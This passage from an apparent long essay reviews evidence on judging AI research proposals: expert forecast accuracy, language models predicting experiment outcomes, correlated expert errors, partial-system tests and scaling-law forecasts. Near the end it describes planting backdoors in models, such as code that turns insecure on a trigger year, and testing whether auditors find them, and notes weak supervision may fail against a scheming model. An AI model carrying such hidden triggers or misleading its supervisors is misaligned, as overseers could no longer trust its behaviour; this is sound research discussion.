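The data are very sparse, but people who work on general AI now seem to expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do, and their forecasts are closer to those of futurists than to those of their colleagues. This may be because of what they know, but it may equally be because people who think general AI is a century away are less likely to spend a career on it.

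The corrected figures no longer support the finding that experts do no better than others, but they don't establish the opposite either. They show what each group predicted, not how accurate it was, which has to be judged from forecasters' later records. The faulty column doesn't affect the evidence of disagreement. Predictions were commonly fifty years apart, and when two dates differ by that much, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. The argument from the features of the task is also unaffected, because it didn't use the spreadsheet.

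The error was found only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. Anyone who reads that "experts" believe something about AI should ask who classified them as experts, and by what rule.

### What reviewers missed before anyone ran the experiments

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is close to the hardest task for an expert. Experts should find it much easier to judge a three-month research project in their own field, and experimenters can find out who was right about the project.

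*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert scores for research ideas about language models before and after the ideas were carried out. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored written ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a researcher or an AI agent had produced them, and had preferred the agent's. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, assigned at random, spending 103 hours on average. They could adjust details of the experiment but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers on the same scale.

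| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On average, the first reviewers rated the effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly right but overrated that of the AI ideas by nearly two points. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but the study included only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, so that difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the first reviewers misjudged the AI ideas than that human ideas are better.

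The average score for human ideas was accurate, but that is little help to a funder, who has to choose between individual proposals. In most cases, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards. AI ideas that were rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, many of them assumed that the method would work and judged how good it would be if it did. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that a successful version would deserve publication. Reviewers of the finished projects considered the results, but also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and badly chosen measures. Most of those faults could in principle have been spotted in the plan, but few people had looked for them.

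Six AI ideas had also included plans for evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, and this had impressed at least one reviewer. The researchers who carried out the ideas used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving these six out doesn't change the findings.

The study covered only new ways of prompting language models, and the scores after the experiments are still opinions, though much better informed ones. Still, the funder can take an easy precaution by asking reviewers to rate separately how much the idea would matter if it worked and how likely it is to work. If they give only a single score, she could mistake enthusiasm about the idea's importance for confidence that it will work.

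### Choosing the better of two ideas

An opinion about which of two methods will score higher is easier to check, because a published experiment supplies the answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 25 specialists in language processing judged 45 such pairs, with five specialists on each of five topics. They read descriptions of the two ideas and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks, taking about nine minutes per pair. The majority of each panel was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%).

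The experts did no better than chance. With so few pairs, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%, so they may have some skill that the test was too small to detect. They are unlikely to have much, at least when judging pairs like these at this speed.

Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic and found that these five were right 60% of the time. They call this a ceiling, and it is biased upwards because they used the same pairs to choose the experts and to score them. Each topic had about nine pairs. If five people guessed nine pairs by tossing coins, the most accurate would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is not evidence that one member of each panel knew better than the others.

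The experts' agreement with each other was also weak evidence of a shared understanding. Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people answering at random would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own answer counts towards the majority.

The experts did surprisingly badly, given that researchers in this field run experiments constantly and get results within days. This may be because they get feedback mostly on their own ideas and learn about other people's from published papers, which report far more successes than failures. The experts were also easily misled when the worse of the two ideas was the more mathematical one.

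### Experts who know what they can't predict

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of their own answers to trust, which the researchers in the two experiments above did not do. These judgements proved valuable.

They built 405 questions from studies in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Each question described an experiment and asked for its outcome, as a choice between options, a number or a free answer. Experts answered questions in their own subfields, and three-quarters of them had doctorates. They were right about 20% of the time. (The 48.9% in the other study isn't comparable, since guessing gets half the answers right when there are only two options.)

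The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to predict, and about 80% of the time on those they rated very feasible to predict.

For somebody assessing AI proposals, the experts' ratings matter more than their average accuracy. A funder who knows only that the experts are right 20% of the time would probably ignore them. If she also has their ratings, she can rely on them for the questions with the highest rating and pay for experiments on the rest. She shouldn't expect many questions to have that rating. If experts are right on 80% of those questions, at least 5% of the others and 20% overall, then at most a fifth of the questions can have the highest rating.

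"I can't tell without the experiment" is a useful answer, but most review forms don't offer it as an option. Reviewers who must score every proposal will also score proposals whose results they can't predict, and nobody will be able to tell which scores were guesses.

There are two reasons for caution. The questions came from the natural sciences, and nobody has shown that AI researchers can sort claims about AI equally well. Kahneman and Klein also warn that subjective experience is not a reliable indicator of accuracy, citing Kahneman's own certainty about the officer candidates.

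The two findings may be compatible. Kahneman's confidence came from a vivid impression of a person, whereas experts rating feasibility judge whether established principles are enough to settle a problem. A chemist has seen many experiments go as the textbook says and many others go differently, so she has had a chance to learn to tell the two kinds apart. If that explanation is right, experts' ratings will be good in areas where they have often seen predictions tested, and much less reliable for the architecture claim. A nineteenth-century physicist, for example, might have rated questions about the aether as very feasible, although the aether does not exist.

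The funder can easily check whether the experts know which claims they can predict. She can mix the laboratory's claims with twenty claims from older proposals whose results she knows and the experts don't. If the experts predict the old claims they rated as predictable no more accurately than the other old claims, she should ignore their ratings of the new ones.

### AI models as judges of experiments

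A language model can read a thousand proposals overnight, so it would be very useful if it could predict their results accurately. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested five recent models on eight tasks from old data-science competitions. AI models proposed 288 changes to working programs and carried them out. The five models being tested then received each change, the existing code and its score, and predicted the new score. After failed runs and unusable predictions were excluded, 269 changes remained.

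| Judge | R² | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R² is the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common, so an R² of 1 would mean that the predictions separated better changes from worse ones perfectly. Bansal and colleagues show that, under a simple statistical model, when a judge with an R² of 0.49 ranks a long list of changes, its first choice will bring on average √0.49, or 70%, of the gain that the best change would have brought. The study had no human judges for comparison.

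All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, the best judge typically predicted 1.2. A judge will therefore tend to make the rare proposal that would change a great deal look ordinary, which matters if a funder is looking for one. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so a good record in one area is weak evidence of accuracy in another.

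The 82% probably overstates how well the judge would do on real proposals. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to get a mixture of outcomes, and some of those may have been easy to recognise. A funder sees only proposals that promise an improvement, and has to work out which of them will succeed.

Models seem to need feedback as much as people do. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 picked the better of two ideas about half the time before training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, and 77% of the time afterwards. On the experts' 45 pairs, the full system got 64.4% right, seven pairs more than the panels' majority votes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, got a similar improvement without any training by giving a model records of past experiments from the same research setting. The average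 correlation between its ranking of new experiments and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

A laboratory that keeps complete records of its experiments, including the failures, can use them to build a useful judge of its next small experiment, but no such records exist for machines with twelve modules.

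The models in Sehwag and colleagues' study were also worse than the experts at judging which outcomes they could predict. Fifteen models were right on 14 to 26% of the questions, about as often as the experts, but they were right about 20% of the time whether or not they rated an outcome as predictable. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so later ones may be better at this. The models did do better on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, which suggests that people could decide which questions can be answered from a description, then use a model to help answer them.

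Citing good references does not guarantee good judgement. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents by having them choose research directions using only papers from before a cutoff date, then comparing their choices with what happened. Agents that searched the literature gave answers that were easier to trace to evidence, but their forecasts were only modestly better than a plain model's. Some cited relevant papers but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

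### Is checking a proposal easier than producing one?

Leike and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have argued that judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, and much of the hope for expert review depends on this claim. A person who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. People who could never design a phone can tell a good one from a bad one, and scientists review papers in a small fraction of the time it takes to write them. If this also holds for alignment research, people could pick out the good proposals from those AI systems produce, even if they couldn't have written them themselves.

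John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that checking work isn't, in general, easier than doing it. For example, anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. In security, a careful programmer can write a simple, safe program, while a reviewer who receives a complicated one has to find every hole in it, including kinds she has never heard of. Buyers also judge phones mostly by what they can notice, so even millions of satisfied customers won't reveal a fault that doesn't show in ordinary use.

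A checker doesn't have to find a flaw herself if someone else can point it out, and a flaw is often easy to confirm once you know where to look. She can pay critics, or have one AI system criticise another's work. This helps when a critic can find the flaw and demonstrate it, but not when the critics share the author's blind spot or when the argument about the flaw is as hard to judge as the original proposal.

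The two sides are partly talking about different claims. Everything needed to check a sudoku is on the page, and the same is true of a mathematical proof written so that a computer can verify it. Most of the evidence about a design for general intelligence doesn't exist yet. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study were much better informed after somebody had spent a hundred hours on each idea, and their task was easier because most of the checking had already been done by experiment.

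Even for a design, finding a fault is usually easier than ruling out all faults. Suppose that 20% of proposals are good, and that a reviewer finds a fatal flaw in 60% of bad proposals and wrongly reports one in 5% of good ones. If she reports a flaw, the chance that the proposal is good drops from 20% to about 2%. If she reports none, it rises only to about 37%. If the author hides flaws so well that the reviewer finds them in only 20% of bad proposals, a report of no flaws raises the chance to only about 23%. The funder should therefore give a specific objection much more weight than a general approval, and should be especially careful with approvals when the author, human or AI, has had a lot of practice at pleasing reviewers.

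### Why ten experts can be worth fewer than two

The usual remedy for an unreliable opinion is to ask more people, which works if their mistakes are independent. AI experts may make similar mistakes, because they read the same papers, use the same benchmarks and know one another. The risk also applies to a survey of staff at a single AI company, who have all seen the same internal results.

Suppose that each expert's estimate has an error with variance s², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The sum of n such errors has a variance made up of n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size rs². Dividing by n² gives

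variance of the mean = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The second part shrinks as the panel grows, but the first part stays the same. With k independent experts the variance would be s²/k, so a panel of n experts is equivalent to 1/(r + (1 − r)/n) independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1/0.55, or about 1.8, independent experts.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts |
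|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Five experts with a correlation of 0.2 provide more information than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5. A funder with money for more opinions should spend it on people from other backgrounds, such as a neuroscientist, an engineer who has seen a similar project fail, or someone who thinks the whole approach is wrong. Asking one AI model the same question ten times probably belongs near the bottom of the table.

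Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is, because they move all the estimates in the same direction and so don't show up as disagreement. If ten experts' errors each have variance s² and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the expected variance among their estimates is only 0.5s². A funder who treats the experts as independent will divide this by ten and get 0.05s² for the variance of their average. The true variance is 0.55s², eleven times as much, so her margin of error should be more than three times as wide as she calculates.

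The formula assumes that all the experts are equally good and that any two are equally alike. Nobody knows r exactly, but the old claims used to test the experts' ratings can also give a rough estimate of it. If the experts tend to be wrong about the same claims, r is high.

### A procedure for asking experts

These results suggest an order of work for the funder.

1. **Ask whether anyone can judge the claim.** Each expert rates from 1 to 5 how well somebody could predict the outcome without building the system, and gives a reason. The old claims go into the same list. The experts do this before anyone asks for a forecast, so that they don't feel obliged to defend one.
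2. **Choose people whose mistakes will differ.** The funder looks for different training, employers and opinions of the approach. She removes the authors' names from the proposal where she can. Where she can't, she can use a question adapted from Armstrong and Sotala and ask whether the argument would seem equally convincing from someone else.
3. **Collect the estimates separately.** Each expert gives a probability in private, with one answer for whether the idea will work and another for how much it would matter. A discussion at this stage would raise the correlation between their errors before she had anything on record.
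4. **Record the reasons.** Each expert writes down the main consideration on each side and one result that would change her mind. If two experts disagree, these notes often show which assumption divides them, and that assumption may be something a test can settle.
5. **Share the reasons and ask again.** The experts read one another's notes without names and revise their estimates in private. The funder keeps both sets. If a revision cites a new fact, it is an improvement, but if everybody merely moves towards the middle, the panel has gained agreement and no information.
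6. **Combine the answers.** She takes the median for the claims that the experts consider predictable, and reports the range beside it. For the others she reports that the experts can't tell.

Fixed criteria can improve the fourth step. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality test results. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, then applied those weights mechanically to new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it came from, because it treated similar patients the same way every time. A funder with many similar proposals can ask her experts which features they look for and how much each one counts, then score every proposal by that rule. This consistency doesn't help with a single unusual proposal, because there are no similar ones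 to score the same way.

Suppose she puts two of the laboratory's claims to eight experts. The first is that the pilot prototype will do more office jobs than a version with the connections between modules switched off. Six of the eight rate this claim 4 or 5 because they have seen similar comparisons, and their probabilities run from 55% to 80%, with a median of 70%. If their ratings held up on the old claims, she can use the median.

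The second claim is that twelve working modules would be enough for human-level intelligence. Seven of the eight experts rate it at 1 or 2, and their probabilities run from 2% to 60%. The median is 10%, the same as her own guess, but she shouldn't record this as confirmation, because seven of the experts have told her that they don't know. She has learnt that more opinions won't settle this claim, and that she should spend the rest of her budget on experiments with the prototype.

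## Getting evidence from partial and smaller systems

Experiments with a prototype produce stand-in evidence, meaning results from a smaller, partial or simulated system that people use to judge one they can't test yet. The laboratory's pilot will produce this evidence from both the finished memory module, which is one of the machine's twelve parts, and the prototype, which is a small version of the whole machine. The laboratory could attribute poor results from the module to the missing parts, and poor results from the prototype to its small size. The funder has to know when to accept these explanations.

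### Why an unfinished mind might look useless

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore argue for patience with an unfinished design. They were working on OpenCog, a design for general AI that combines several memory systems, each with its own way of learning. They noticed that researchers could suggest reasonable tests for a finished human-level machine, such as earning a university degree like any other student, but nobody had a convincing test for a machine halfway to that level.

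Candidate tests include making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, completing an elementary school's reading curriculum and learning any video game by playing it. For each test, some researchers believed that only a system well on the way to general intelligence could pass, while others expected that a narrow program could too.

Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation starts with a hypothesis they call cognitive synergy, that human-level intelligence depends on many parts working together. In their simplified example, a machine needs ten parts. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They don't claim that any real design is this simple.

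The second step is that, for any given task, some much simpler program does better than six of those parts working together. They suggest that building a part to work with nine others is harder than building one to work alone, and say this matches their experience with OpenCog. If both steps are right, a narrow program will beat an unfinished general system on every intermediate test.

They conclude that developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". Two-thirds of a general AI, like two-thirds of a human brain, may not be much use. On this view, weak early results need not mean the design is wrong. They call the argument qualitative and say they have proved nothing.

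### Ten parts that all have to work

Arithmetic shows how the first step could be true. Suppose a machine completes a task only if all its parts work, and each part fails independently. The machine's chance of success is then the parts' reliabilities multiplied together.

| Reliability of each part | Machine with ten parts | Program with three parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
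| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

If every part must work and parts fail independently, the ten-part machine succeeds about 11% of the time when each part is 80% reliable, while a narrow program that needs only three such parts succeeds about 51% of the time. Raising each part's reliability to 95% would make the machine succeed about 60% of the time.

Progress is also easier to detect by testing parts separately. Suppose engineers improve one of the ten parts from 0.80 to 0.95 without changing the others. The whole machine's success rate rises only from 10.7% to 12.8%, and a tester would need about 4,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the part by itself would take only about 75 trials of each version. A weak overall score is therefore a poor reason to reject the machine, but the engineers should be able to show that its parts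 are improving.

This only works if the developers know which parts matter and can test them separately. A commenter on the essay who worked in neuropsychology described a similar difficulty. Clinicians can reliably detect that a patient plans badly after a brain injury, but planning uses many mental processes, and it is very hard to tell which ones the injury damaged.

Richard Loosemore, another researcher who commented, thought the problem was worse than Goertzel and Wigmore had suggested, because the same sensitivity exists inside each part. He expected that, for many designs, even a slight improvement in behaviour would require an enormous change in mechanism that nobody might ever find. A team hoping to improve its system through small changes could therefore work for years without progress. He proposed staying close to the design of the human mind, because evolution had already found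 designs there that small changes can improve.

Loosemore also proposed judging a machine by how it had acquired a skill. He would be interested in a coffee-making machine only if it had learned its skills, up to and including making coffee. Goertzel replied that a developer could program the final skill in advance and have the machine reveal it gradually.

Another reader asked why the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text, wasn't a test that nobody could game. Goertzel answered that the easiest way to improve slightly was to adjust an existing compression program, which would teach little about general intelligence. He thought a humanlike mind connected to a compressor would probably do very well, but doubted that the contest could measure anything between an adjusted compressor and such a mind.

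### An argument that protects every design

Goertzel and Wigmore's argument applies to a hopeless design as well as a sound one. If both would perform badly when half finished, a bad result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the funder's estimate should hardly change. She gave the twelve-module plan a 5% chance of success. The argument may justify keeping that estimate after early failures, but not raising it. The laboratory could also repeat the argument every year until the money ran out.

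Goertzel and Wigmore say they would welcome a good measure of partial progress. In the comments, Goertzel conceded that people who accept a particular approach can measure progress within it. But he considered it hard to find a measure based only on what a system accomplishes, one that requires no knowledge of its internals or belief in its principles.

In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues distinguish black-box tests, which examine only a system's behaviour, from white-box tests, which can also examine its insides, including the performance of separate modules. They say black-box tests are usually better for comparing different systems fairly, while white-box tests help to find weak points. They also recommend measuring how a system learns, including how fast it learns, how much it retains and whether new knowledge interferes with old.

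The funder can therefore use the prototype to test a prediction of the laboratory's own theory. If the modules depend on each other, the benefit of connecting both should exceed the sum of their separate benefits. Suppose the prototype does 10 of 100 office jobs with its memory and planning modules both disconnected, 14 with only memory connected and 13 with only planning. If the benefits just add together, it should do about 17 with both. A score of 30 would suggest that each module makes the other more useful, while a score near 17 would count against the laboratory's explanation of why its design should work. With only 100 jobs, though, the difference between 17 and 30 could be luck, so she should use several hundred.

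An evaluator can also test a partial system for something the finished system would need. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve such requirements, with a public test for each. The system receives a stream of ten-bit signals without being told what they mean, and has to learn to predict the next one. On this account, failing any test rules out general intelligence, but passing all twelve doesn't establish it. A developer who knows the tests can build a system to pass them, so a pass counts as evidence only if the developer didn't know them. Šprogar reports no such pass so far.

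A failure is informative only if the requirement is necessary, and that is a hypothesis. One of Šprogar's requirements is that a system start with no knowledge of its environment, and a developer whose machine starts with some may reasonably object. The funder can avoid this dispute by agreeing on requirements with the laboratory beforehand. For example, they might agree that the design has failed if the memory module forgets its first 1,000 documents whenever it reads another 1,000.

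### What the progress of language models shows

Goertzel also predicted how general AI programs would do on a good test, which would consist of many different tasks that nobody had announced in advance. He expected most programs to do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness, when their abilities would jump and then improve steadily. A general system that improves step by step from a low level could therefore count against the argument.

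Language models have done something like this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on seven benchmarks, in subjects from school mathematics to programming, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. On six of the seven it also beat the best earlier system, including those specially trained or engineered for that benchmark. Those earlier systems were often language models themselves, so general systems were already competing with specialised ones before GPT-4. Later models have continued to improve, and GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 on the ten categories of mental ability.

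Later evidence also counts against Goertzel's position in the Hutter Prize exchange. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, and a program that predicts text well can also compress it well. Language models have improved steadily at prediction through the middle range where he doubted that progress would show. They don't win the prize, because its rules count the size of the program.

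This is strong evidence against the claim that narrow programs will beat an unfinished general system on every intermediate test, but much weaker evidence about OpenCog or the twelve-module machine. A small language model has the same kinds of parts as a large one, so its success is little evidence of how a machine with parts missing would perform. Developers have also known most of the benchmarks in advance, which Goertzel's test was meant to prevent. And steady progress so far doesn't show that progress will continue as far as human-level intelligence.

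The change matters mostly because it shifts the burden of proof to developers. In 2011 a developer could say that nobody had found a way to show partial progress towards general AI. A developer who says this today has to explain why her approach can't show partial progress when another approach could.

### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Researchers can build small but complete systems in several sizes and see how the results change with size. Language model developers do this with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word), then average the results. A loss of 3.7 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 2.5%, and a loss of 2.7 means about 6.7%.

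As developers use more computing power, the loss tends to follow a curve that researchers call a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the amount of computing used in training. E is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A is how far the loss is above the floor when C is 1, and α says how quickly that distance shrinks. With E = 1.7, A = 2 and α = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

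| Computing (C) | Distance above the floor | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 3.29 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 2.20 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes about a fifth of the remaining distance. To make a forecast, developers train several small models, fit E, A and α to the results, and extend the curve to the size they want to build.

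The floor is easy to get wrong because the small models' losses are far above it. A power law drawn through the first two rows without a floor predicts a loss of 2.60 at C = 1,000, which is only 0.10 too low, but 1.82 at C = 1,000,000, which is 0.38 too low. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a fit without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Adding the floor cut the average forecasting error on one text-prediction benchmark from about 22% to 6% for one set of models, and to 10% for another.

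Even a fit that includes a floor can predict badly far beyond the data. A second curve, with E = 1.4, A = 2.3 and α = 0.083, stays within 0.015 of the first from C = 1 to C = 1,000. Ordinary noise between training runs could hide this difference. At C = 1,000,000 the two curves are about 0.07 apart, and at a billion about 0.14. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends repeating runs from different random starting points, and leaving some of the small models out of the fit to check whether the curve predicts them.

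### How well the forecasts have done

The most famous forecasts of this kind were OpenAI's for GPT-4. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. It fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and used no partial results from GPT-4 itself. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

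OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

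The omission matters because the hardest problems show whether a new model can do something new. The smaller models almost never solved them, so OpenAI couldn't estimate how quickly performance was improving. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On the Hindsight Neglect task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI says it registered the programming forecasts before training finished, but it published them together with the results. Outsiders had to take its word for the timing, and couldn't know whether it had made other forecasts that failed. More recent projects have registered their forecasts in public. In *About Delphi*, Marin, a project that develops language models openly, describes its forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 300 times less computing than the final run and came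 within 0.2% of the run's loss.

Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that Marin also forecast a loss of 2.252 for a larger model, and that the finished model achieved a lower loss. That is a better result for the model, but it is still a forecasting error. A forecaster needs to state a range in advance so that everyone can tell whether such a result counts as a correct forecast.

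The method can work outside language too. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a fit to small models of particle physics data that predicted the loss of five models trained afterwards. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

### When a small model misleads

A small model can do badly because its developers chose poor settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as how quickly a model adjusts as it learns. When they tried only four combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

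Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. If she compares the two sizes after so little tuning, she will probably overestimate the benefit of size. If she compares a new design with an old one that its developers have tuned for years, she may reject a good design.

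Lourie and colleagues then used small models to decide whether a transformer, the design behind most language models, should rescale the numbers inside the network before or after each processing step. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with the compute of a handful of billion-parameter runs. When they let each design's curve have its own floor, "after" seemed to win if they extended the curves far enough beyond the sizes they had tested, but when they assumed that both had the same floor, "before" stayed ahead.

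They sensibly chose "before" because it did better at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune. They also knew the accepted answer when they began, so an unsettled question would be a harder test of the method. The funder should be similarly cautious if the laboratory shows her two curves that cross at a size far beyond that of its largest prototype.

### Why loss is easier to predict than success at a task

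The funder wants to know whether the machine will do the job, and she may not be able to tell from a forecast of its loss.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict as models scale up. A model is marked right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other listed answer. The probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could have written, improves fairly predictably with more computing power, but the mark also depends on how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

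Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the next most likely answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The larger model is three times as likely to produce the correct answer, so its loss on that answer is lower, at 2.8 instead of 3.9. But if only the most likely answer is graded, the larger model gets wrong a question that the small model gets right.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models. On one set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other answer options, the correlation was strong for only about 40% of the questions, and converting the probabilities into scores weakened it further.

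A ten-step job is completed only if every step succeeds, so steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden leap in completed jobs. Loss can also show progress that doesn't appear in test scores. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) describes a model that never did better than guessing on a set of science questions, even though its loss on them followed a regular curve.

Evidence on how often task forecasts work is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, results rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss improved.

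Apparently minor experimental choices also changed the results. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one research team's models but improved steadily in another's, perhaps partly because the teams offered different numbers of answer options. In another case, measuring loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text reversed the ranking of two training datasets. Lourie and colleagues stress that their result describes current practice and that improved methods may do better.

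Some researchers are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, find that a simple power law can accurately describe benchmark accuracy if developers keep the ratio of training data to parameters fixed. Others, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) explains, first predict the loss on the correct answers and then convert it into accuracy, using small models that need about 1% of the final model's computing. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) objects to relying on the average loss. It instead trains a network on the losses for individual tokens and the model's earlier scores to predict a range of accuracies rather than a single figure.

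These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the successful forecasts hold many things constant. Lourie, Cho and colleagues say that loss is a guide to ability only while the training data stay the same. Two models trained on the same data with equal loss tend to have similar abilities, but this may not hold if the data differ. A developer who plans to change the data, the design and the size all at once has no existing trend to extrapolate. The funder should accept a task forecast only if the laboratory has shown a smooth trend for that task in its own prototypes.

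### Planted faults and weaker supervisors

Safety researchers often need a stand-in for a system that would be dangerous to study or that doesn't exist yet. One method is to plant a fault in a model, for example by training it to write secure code when a prompt mentions one year and insecure code when it mentions another. The researchers then test whether further training removes the fault, or whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can score the auditors.

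An audit's results on planted faults carry over to natural faults only if the two are about equally easy to find. Suppose an audit catches 90% of planted faults and never raises a false alarm, and the funder thinks a new model has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden fault. If the audit also catches 90% of natural faults, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If it catches only 30% of natural faults, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 15%. A fault that researchers added in a few hours of extra training may be simpler, or more separate from the model's other behaviour, than one that developed over months. Researchers should therefore plant faults in several different ways and give the most weight to results for the planted faults that most resemble the natural ones they are worried about.

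The other method deals with a future problem, which is how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers let a small model play the part of the people. It labels a set of examples, making mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. They then compare the result with the same large model trained on correct labels:

share of gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

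If a small model scores 60% and a large model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the gap between them is 20 points. If the large model scores 72% when trained on weak labels instead, it has recovered 12 of those points, or 60% of the gap. In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents outperformed human researchers on this kind of problem.

These experiments are evidence about human supervisors only if the small model's mistakes resemble human ones. The large model can ignore random mistakes fairly easily, but people may make the same mistake every time, and a model could learn to repeat it. The large model may also have seen correct human answers during its earlier training, and no such answers will exist for problems beyond human ability. Finally, the large model in these experiments usually has no reason to mislead its supervisor, and a test without such a reason can't show that the method would work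 on a model that schemes.

### A checklist for stand-in evidence

Before the laboratory runs its next prototype, the funder can ask for four things in writing.

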